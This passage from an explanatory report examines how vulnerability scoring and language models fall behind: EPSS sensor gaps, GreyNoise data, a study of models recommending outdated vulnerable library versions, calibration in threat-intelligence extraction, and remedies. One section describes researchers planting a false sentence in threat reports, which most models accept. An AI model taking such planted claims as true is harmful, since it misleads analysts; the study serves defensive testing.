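Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that most of the sensors face the public internet, so they are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices, cars or industrial equipment. For example, network sensors are unlikely to detect attacks that use CVE-2022-37418, a flaw in the remote keyless entry of certain cars. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), another independent comparison, also reports very low EPSS scores for vulnerabilities in some kinds of asset.

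A low score in such cases can pass the 30-day check even when it is wrong. Suppose attackers exploit 300 of 1,000 vulnerabilities in hospital equipment, but sensors record only 20. A model trained on those records predicts a probability of about 2%. Thirty days later, the sensors again record 20, so the scores look well calibrated. Retraining on these records would repeat the error in the next model, so a hospital needs other evidence, such as warnings from the equipment's manufacturer.

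The sensors can also overcount. They record any attempt, even if it fails or the target does not have the vulnerability, and they do not distinguish researchers from criminals. EPSS's developers believe that researchers cause only a small part of the activity, but have no reliable way to measure their share. An EPSS score therefore estimates the probability that a sensor somewhere will record an attempt, not the chance that a particular company will suffer a breach.

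The makers reply that their data, though it misses some attacks, plausibly represents mass exploitation. They also widened the data in V4, adding malware activity and detections on individual computers, and reported evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, compared with almost 8,000 in December 2022. Some of that rise may come from better detection rather than more attacks. An older model can then seem to forecast too little exploitation simply because the records have become more complete.

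### GreyNoise on training data that arrives too late

GreyNoise runs internet sensors and supplies some of EPSS's exploitation records. Its intelligence director, Nishawn Smagh, criticises security models more broadly in a column that ExecutiveBiz summarises in *GreyNoise Report Warns AI Models May Lag Behind Emerging Cyber Threats*. He argues that developers train models on breach logs, malware samples and incident reports, which become available only after someone has confirmed an attack. By then, attackers may have moved on.

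His main evidence comes from GreyNoise's *2026 State of the Edge Report* (2026), which covers 2.97 billion malicious sessions. GreyNoise's press release gives the period as 23 July to 31 December 2025. GreyNoise found that 52% of attempts at remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine, came from internet addresses with no history in its data. The figure was 38% for attempts to bypass a login and 29% for reconnaissance.

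These figures show that a blocklist built from GreyNoise's past records would have missed the sources of about half of the most serious attempts. On the report's web page, GreyNoise also claims that no threat feed had these addresses yet. Its sensors cannot establish that, because other companies may already have recorded addresses that were new to GreyNoise. The company also sells this kind of data. The differences between the three percentages are more informative than the 52% alone, since gaps in GreyNoise's coverage would affect all three. These differences suggest that attackers save new addresses for their more serious attempts.

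EPSS scores the vulnerability rather than the attacker, and a sensor can recognise a known exploit from any address, so a new attacker address does not by itself make EPSS outdated. GreyNoise's figures also do not include a test of any AI model.

Another GreyNoise finding is more relevant to EPSS, which cannot score a vulnerability before it is published. The company identified 216 spikes in unusual activity against systems such as firewalls and routers. A related vulnerability was disclosed within three weeks of half the spikes, and within six weeks of 80%. ExecutiveBiz notes that this does not prove causation. It is also unclear how often a disclosure would follow a randomly chosen date. If a manufacturer disclosed a vulnerability every month, a disclosure would follow any date within six weeks, even without a spike.

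GreyNoise recommends giving models earlier signals, such as the time an address first appears. Developers could add these signals as inputs and keep confirmed exploitation as the label, so that training determines how much the signals help.

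## Language models that supply outdated software versions and threat knowledge

EPSS receives new data about vulnerabilities every day, even when its scoring model is old, but a language model relies on its training and the prompt unless someone connects it to a search tool or a database. Developers use language models to write code that depends on third-party software, and security analysts use them to extract facts from reports about attackers. In both jobs, an answer that was right when the training text was written can be wrong by the time someone reads it.

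### Why effective knowledge is older than the cutoff

Most of a model's training text is older than its knowledge cutoff. The age of the information in an answer depends on how often each fact appears in that text.

Most programs use libraries, which are packages of code that other developers publish and update. After each release of a library, people write tutorials, forum answers and project files that mention its version number, and few people update them later. Older releases have had more time to accumulate these mentions.

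Suppose a library has three releases and a model's cutoff is December 2024.

| Version | Released | Mentions in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | March 2022 | 6,000 |
| 2.1 | March 2023 | 3,000 |
| 2.2 | June 2024 | 1,000 |

In June 2024, researchers disclose a vulnerability in versions 2.0 and 2.1, and the developers release 2.2 to fix it. Most mentions of 2.0 in the training text date from before the disclosure, when it was a safe choice, and appear in working code. Only 50 documents in the training text warn about the vulnerability.

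A model that reproduces the proportions in the table gives version 2.0 in 60% of its answers and a vulnerable version in 90% of them. If it always picks the most likely version, it gives 2.0 every time. The probability it assigns to "2.0" reflects how often people wrote that number, which has little to do with whether the version is still safe.

A developer who uses this model in October 2026 gets a software version that is 55 months old, because the version came out 33 months before the model's training cutoff and the cutoff is 22 months old.

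*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a language model wrote plausible code that used the Python library cryptography and specified version 41.0.3. That version installs without an error message but has seven known vulnerabilities.

### Ten models and a thousand programming questions

Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens using 1,000 Python questions posted from 2020 to 2025 on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The accepted answers used 267 libraries. Ten language models answered each question twice, once with instructions to give the version number in a comment beside each library and once with instructions to write a requirements file, the list an installer uses to fetch a program's libraries.

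The researchers then processed each answer in four steps:

1. They extracted the names and versions of the libraries. If the model gave no version, they filled in the latest release as of February 2026.
2. They checked that each version existed on PyPI, the public archive of Python libraries.
3. They looked up each version in a February 2026 copy of OSV, a public vulnerability database.
4. They installed the libraries under Python 3.12 and ran a type checker, which can detect calls to functions that the installed version lacks.

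They also ran code for 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with ready-made tests.

The models gave versions in comments for 27% to 95% of library uses, but in requirements files for only 6% to 59%. The table shows the results for comments. An asterisk marks a cutoff that the researchers got by asking the model, because its developer had not published one.

| Model | Cutoff | Library uses with a version | Tasks with a known vulnerability | Tasks that installed and passed the type check | BigCodeBench tasks passed |
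|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 95.2% | 46.2% | 63.2% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | 88.4% | 50.5% | 46.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 91.3% | 50.7% | 50.6% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | May 2025* | 70.3% | 54.0% | 37.6% | 15.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | April 2024* | 71.9% | 55.7% | 41.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026* | 94.2% | 50.4% | 46.1% | 9.8% |
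| Qwen3-235B | December 2024* | 62.3% | 51.7% | 34.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024* | 26.8% | 36.7% | 44.6% | 16.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | June 2024* | 91.2% | 52.1% | 19.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | 57.9% | 51.7% | 25.4% | 8.2% |

Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions had a vulnerability rated high or critical. A known vulnerability does not always put a program at risk, because the program may never use the affected function. The study also included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, so its rates are probably higher than those for Python code in general.

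The counts of vulnerable versions include releases that the researchers filled in as well as those the models supplied. The most common vulnerable version was Django 6.0.1, with 400 uses across all ten models. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the cutoffs of nine of the ten models, so the researchers probably filled in most of those 400.

The problem is small for models that nearly always gave a version. GPT-5.4 left out the version in about 115 library uses, so it specified at least 712 of its 827 vulnerable versions itself. The best evidence therefore comes from the five models that gave versions for at least 88% of library uses. Their answers contained a known vulnerability in 46% to 52% of tasks.

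### Similar versions despite different cutoffs

The median software version each model specified came out well before that model's knowledge cutoff. The lag ranged from 9 months for Kimi-K2.5 to 31 months for Qwen3.5-397B, but both figures depend on cutoffs that the models themselves supplied, which may be wrong. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is better documented, had a lag of about 16 months.

The release dates are more reliable than the lags. Models with later cutoffs did not consistently supply newer versions. The median software version Kimi-K2.5 supplied came out in July 2023, and the median for Qwen3.5-397B came out in June 2023, although the two models' stated cutoffs are 21 months apart. The medians for the two Qwen3 models were March and May 2023.

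The models also tended to specify the same versions. For requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the versions in comments were 2.31.0, although PyPI has more than 50 releases. For numpy, 43% were 1.24.3. Version 2.31.0 of requests was also among the most common vulnerable versions, so one outdated version can end up in many programs. A developer who asks a second model will often get the same version.

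Wang and colleagues attribute this agreement to training text in which the same popular releases appear most often. They did not examine that text, but a shared source would explain why models from competing developers behave alike.

Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the vulnerabilities in the software versions it supplied were public before its training cutoff, so warnings about them could have been in its training text. The rest became public later, so the model could not have learned about them in training.

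A few versions were released after the model's stated cutoff. Six models gave numpy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025, although their stated cutoffs fell between April 2024 and January 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models extrapolated from earlier version numbers. Some of the training text may instead have been newer than the stated cutoffs suggest.

Most of the ten models now have successors, so the exact rates may be out of date. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026), a study of threat reports from October 2026, already used newer models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The ten-model study also did not test coding agents, which can look up versions, run the code and correct their own errors.

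### Old libraries on a newer Python

An outdated version can also stop a program from running. With versions in comments, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20% of the BigCodeBench tasks. Most of their programs failed before any test ran, typically because the libraries would not install.

On BigCodeBench, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers installed and passed the type check under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12. The rate fell partly because Python 3.12 no longer includes distutils, a module that many older libraries need during installation.

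The researchers confirmed that the choice of version often caused the failure. They took answers that had failed to install and had no known vulnerabilities, then replaced the failing versions with releases up to three steps older or newer. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, without any change to the code.

Some failures had nothing to do with age. MiniMax-M2.5 produced invalid Python in 337 of its 1,000 answers with comments.

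The models also invented versions. About 11% of the versions in comments did not match any release on PyPI, and most of these were plausible numbers that nobody had published. Several models gave version 4.8.0 of opencv-python, for example, although its real version numbers have four parts, such as 4.8.0.74. An installer rejects a version that does not exist, so the developer notices at once, whereas an old version with a vulnerability usually installs without warning.

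An invented library name is more dangerous, because an attacker can publish malware under that name. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 16 models in which 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models did not exist. Newer training data would not necessarily prevent either kind of invention.

### Instructions and version lists

Wang and colleagues then tried to reduce the vulnerabilities without retraining the models. They first instructed the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. In a separate test, the prompt listed a version of each library, which a program had selected using OSV and PyPI. The program chose the newest release with no known vulnerabilities or, if every release had some, the one with the fewest.

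| Model | Tasks with a known vulnerability | With the instruction | With the version list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |
| Range for all ten models | 36.7–55.7% | 36.8–54.9% | 10.9–27.6% |

The instruction lowered the rate by at most 2.2 percentage points and raised it for some models. Wang and colleagues suggest that, even if the training text contained the warning, the models cannot reliably connect a version number to its vulnerabilities while writing code, which an instruction to be careful does not fix.

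The version list worked much better because it gave the models the missing facts. Some vulnerabilities remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release free of vulnerabilities. The models also used libraries that were not on the list and chose the versions of those libraries themselves.

This test favored the list because the researchers used the same copy of OSV to choose the versions and judge the answers. It shows that models mostly follow a list they are given, but not how soon such a list goes out of date.

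The list also made more of the code run. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 46% of the BigCodeBench tasks, up from 7%. GPT-5.4 already had few installation problems, and its pass rate fell from 48.6% to 46.7%. Adding descriptions of each library's functions to the prompt made little further difference.

### Confidence scores on threat reports

Security analysts use language models for threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the vulnerabilities they exploit. Like other cybersecurity models, these can give wrong answers with high confidence, but much of the evidence concerns errors not caused by outdated training data.

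*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports about attacks from 2008 to 2020. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, whereas earlier tests had used single sentences or short paragraphs. In one task, the models extracted facts from a report. In the other, they were given a threat group's name and description and supplied facts about it from their training.

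The researchers measured calibration only for GPT-4o. They derived its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words in each answer. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with the plain prompt, with a prompt containing worked examples, and after fine-tuning (further training on correct answers).

| Task | Item | Plain prompt | With examples | After fine-tuning |
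|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a report | Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| From a report | Attacker group | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| From a report | Vulnerabilities | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| From a report | Attack method | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| From training | Group's goals | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| From training | Type of group | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| From training | Country | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| From training | Vulnerabilities | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
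| From training | Attack method | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Examples and fine-tuning made calibration worse more often than better. A model could also have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.15 when it named the vulnerabilities a group had exploited, but its precision was 0.10 and its recall 0.06. The ECE was low because its answers were nearly always wrong and its low confidence roughly matched its low accuracy.

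All of the reports described attacks from 2020 or earlier, well before these models were released. For the first task, the answer was also in the prompt. Outdated training text therefore cannot explain most of the errors.

Qian re-examined the problem on the same collection with two newer, inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and used OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol for comparison. The models extracted attacker groups, vulnerabilities and attack methods, and gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 100. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.53 to 0.94 for the two inexpensive models and from 0.63 to 0.94 for GPT-6.1-Sol.

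These figures do not show that newer models are worse than GPT-4o. Qian used the confidence the models stated in words. Every extracted name counted as an answer, but the answer key listed only the main names for each attack. GLM-5.3-Flash extracted an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per report, while the key contained at most two.

To find out what the wrong answers were, Qian had two other language models classify a sample of 360 extracted items and used the results to estimate the overall shares:

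- 65.6% were background mentions, such as a vulnerability from an earlier attack.
- 19.9% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key.
- 1.2% had no support in the report.

Qian presents these as shares of the errors, but the categories add up to 100% only if correct answers (10.0%) are included. Background mentions therefore made up about three quarters of the actual errors. Outright invention was rare. The main problem was failing to separate the attack in question from everything else in the report. Human experts have not yet checked the classifications.

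Running the same extraction five times and counting how often each item appeared gave a better confidence score. For vulnerabilities, this lowered the ECE from 0.84–0.94 to 0.16–0.21. The score also ranked correct items above errors more reliably. Among the 30% of attacker groups that DeepSeek-V4-Flash extracted with the highest confidence, half were correct, compared with 32% of all the groups it extracted.

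However, repetition does not show whether an answer is true, because a model can make the same mistake five times if it reads the same misleading sentence each time. Qian inserted one false sentence into each of 45 reports, linking an invented vulnerability to the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the false link in 95.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in all of them. Even when the sentence described the vulnerability as unrelated, DeepSeek-V4-Flash linked it to the attack in 26.7% of cases.

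One part of the study examined change over time, using 30 reports from 2022 to 2025. The scores still helped to rank answers, but thresholds from the older reports no longer fitted. Resetting the thresholds to match the distribution of the new scores partly solved the problem and required no labels.

### Old and recent evidence in conflict

The documents in a model's prompt can also cause it to give an outdated answer. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied failures in general-purpose models and in models adapted for security work. They combined existing tests with real threat reports, then used language models and human reviewers to sort the failures into 15 types.

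One type, a contradiction between outdated and recent evidence, occurred in 17.53% of cases with general-purpose models and 9.66% with security models. In one example, a model had to identify who was exploiting a vulnerability in the file-transfer program MOVEit. It named the group Silence because of a malicious program linked to that group, although later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p.

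Another type of failure involved threats unlike those in the training data, at 22.26% for general-purpose models and 28.26% for security models. This is closer to the ageing of a malware detector, because the model has no earlier example to rely on. The higher rate for security models suggests that specialised training does not protect against this failure. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the security models' narrower knowledge.

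The other types of error included confusing two names for the same malware and treating everything in one bulletin as part of the same attack. Newer training data would not necessarily fix these.

### Looking up current vulnerability records

The most direct remedy for an outdated version is to check it against a live database:

1. A program extracts each library's name and version from the model's answer.
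2. It looks them up in a database such as OSV.
3. If it finds a vulnerability, it blocks the version or returns the record to the model, which then revises its answer.

This lookup does not depend on the model's confidence or training cutoff. It can detect a vulnerability made public yesterday if the database already lists it, but it cannot detect undisclosed ones and may also fail if the library's name in the code differs from its name on PyPI.

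Once found, a vulnerability is not always easy to fix. For 95% of the vulnerable versions in the study by Wang and colleagues, no release with the same major version number was free of known vulnerabilities. A developer may have to move to a new major version and rewrite some of the code. The test was strict, though, because a newer release that fixed a serious vulnerability but still contained a minor one would fail it.

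Lookups are harder when an analyst starts with a description instead of a library's name and version. *HackerSignal* (Ampel and Samtani, 2026) tested whether search models could match texts about attacks and vulnerabilities to the right entry among 340,536 descriptions. One test used only vulnerabilities published before 2024 for training and validation, and only later ones for the test questions.

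They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A model gets 1 for a question if the right entry comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. If the right entries for three questions come first, second and tenth, the MRR is the average of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which is 0.53.

The search methods scored between 0.66 and 0.73. Most had not used the older training data, so these scores do not show how quickly a model becomes outdated. Ampel and Samtani did train one model on vulnerabilities from before 2022, and its score on those from 2024 onwards rose from 0.726 to 0.757. Older examples can therefore still help a model search for new vulnerabilities.

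A live database is little help if the search returns the wrong entry, and the search worked best when the question resembled the entry. In a closely related test, one method scored 0.95 on texts from GitHub's advisory database and 0.29 on texts from an archive of exploit code. The best model scored 0.078 on hacker forum posts with the vulnerability numbers removed. Almost a third of those posts were mostly in Cyrillic script, and few repeated the wording of the official description.

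Ampel and Samtani did not test language models that generate answers. Some of their labels were also wrong or incomplete. In a manual check, 79.5% of the links were correct.

### Leaving the version to a package tool

A developer can also ask the model for library names only and let a package tool choose the versions. The tool reads which releases each library supports and looks for a set that works together.

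The requirements files in the study by Wang and colleagues come close to this arrangement because they usually left out the version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 49% of the BigCodeBench tasks with a requirements file and 7% when it put versions in comments.

This advantage disappeared on older versions of Python. Of GPT-5.4's answers with a requirements file, only 3% both installed and passed the type check under Python 3.8, compared with 92% under Python 3.12. The result probably understates how well package tools work, because the researchers filled in the latest release of each library, whereas a real tool can choose an older release that supports the installed Python.

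The newest release of a library is not always safe. GPT-5.4's requirements files specified a version for only about 176 library uses, and the researchers filled in the latest release for the rest. They counted 427 vulnerable versions, so at least 251 of those were latest releases that they had filled in. The newest release may also lack a function that the model's code calls, because the model learned from code written for an older release.

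A team can combine a package tool with a vulnerability check:

1. The model writes the code and names the libraries without versions.
2. A developer confirms that each library exists and is the intended one.
3. The package tool chooses the versions.
4. A tool such as pip-audit checks them for known vulnerabilities, including those of libraries that other libraries need.
5. The team runs its tests and saves the exact versions, so that later installations use the same ones.
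6. It repeats the vulnerability check every day, because a saved version can become unsafe without any change to the program.

If the daily check finds more vulnerabilities than the team can fix, EPSS scores can help it decide which to fix first.

### Dated sources and stale copies

A package tool can't determine which of two conflicting claims in threat reports is current. Meng and colleagues changed how their system selected and presented documents. It favoured recent reports that other sources supported, arranged the evidence by date and labelled each item with the time it referred to. They prompted the model to prefer newer evidence unless it was clearly weaker. If the conflict remained, the model had to present both claims with their dates.

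For unfamiliar threats, the system added recent reports, and the prompt included an instruction for the model to state what was unknown. The table shows how often each type of failure occurred.

| Failure | Models | No remedy | Document changes only | Prompt changes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and recent evidence in conflict | General-purpose | 17.53% | 4.25% | 10.45% | 2.55% |
| Old and recent evidence in conflict | Security | 9.66% | 2.15% | 6.89% | 1.55% |
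| Unfamiliar threats | General-purpose | 22.26% | 19.56% | 11.45% | 7.85% |
| Unfamiliar threats | Security | 28.26% | 24.12% | 14.56% | 11.25% |

Giving the model better documents removed most of the conflicts between old and recent evidence, but helped much less with unfamiliar threats. One likely reason is that there may be few useful reports to retrieve about a new threat. Asking the model to admit uncertainty helped more with these threats. Meng and colleagues designed these remedies for failures they had already found, so a test on later reports would give a fairer estimate of how well they work.

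They also tested whether an answer stayed the same when they changed details such as a report's date. This check is useful for questions about who carried out an attack, since the report's date should not affect the answer. It would be misleading for questions about which patch to install, because the correct answer changes over time.

A date label helps only if the document is current. Suppose that on 1 March an assistant saves a copy of an advisory that recommends version 2.2 of a program. On 10 March, the developers discover that 2.2 fixes only part of the problem and change the advisory to recommend 2.3. On 1 April, the assistant retrieves its saved copy, recommends 2.2 and cites the official advisory. Sorting by date does not help, because the saved copy is the newest one the assistant has.

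To prevent this, the system can record when it last checked each document and fetch important ones again before answering. If it cannot reach the source, it should show the date of the saved copy. It should check the database again for software versions, even if an earlier answer included a result.

A recent document can also be wrong, or repeat an old claim under a new date. As Qian's false sentences show, one statement can easily change a model's answer, so an analyst still has to confirm important claims with an independent source.

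### Retraining the language model

Retraining moves the cutoff forward and can add facts about new attackers, vulnerabilities and releases, but it does not remove the larger amount of older text from the training data. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest stated cutoff of the ten models, yet half of the software versions it specified came out in June 2023 or earlier.

Wang and colleagues also propose changing the training data, though they did not test this. Developers could find software versions that appear often in the data and have known vulnerabilities, then give text that mentions them less weight or add a warning to it. They would need to update these weights and warnings before every training run, because a version without a warning today may need one next month.

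Fine-tuning is cheaper than full retraining, but it can damage calibration. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on threat reports and group profiles, its expected calibration error on questions about which vulnerabilities a group had exploited rose from 0.15 to 0.91, and it no longer named any of them correctly. A team should therefore test both accuracy and calibration before it uses a fine-tuned model. Even a successful update cannot include vulnerabilities disclosed after the new cutoff, so looking those up still requires a current database.
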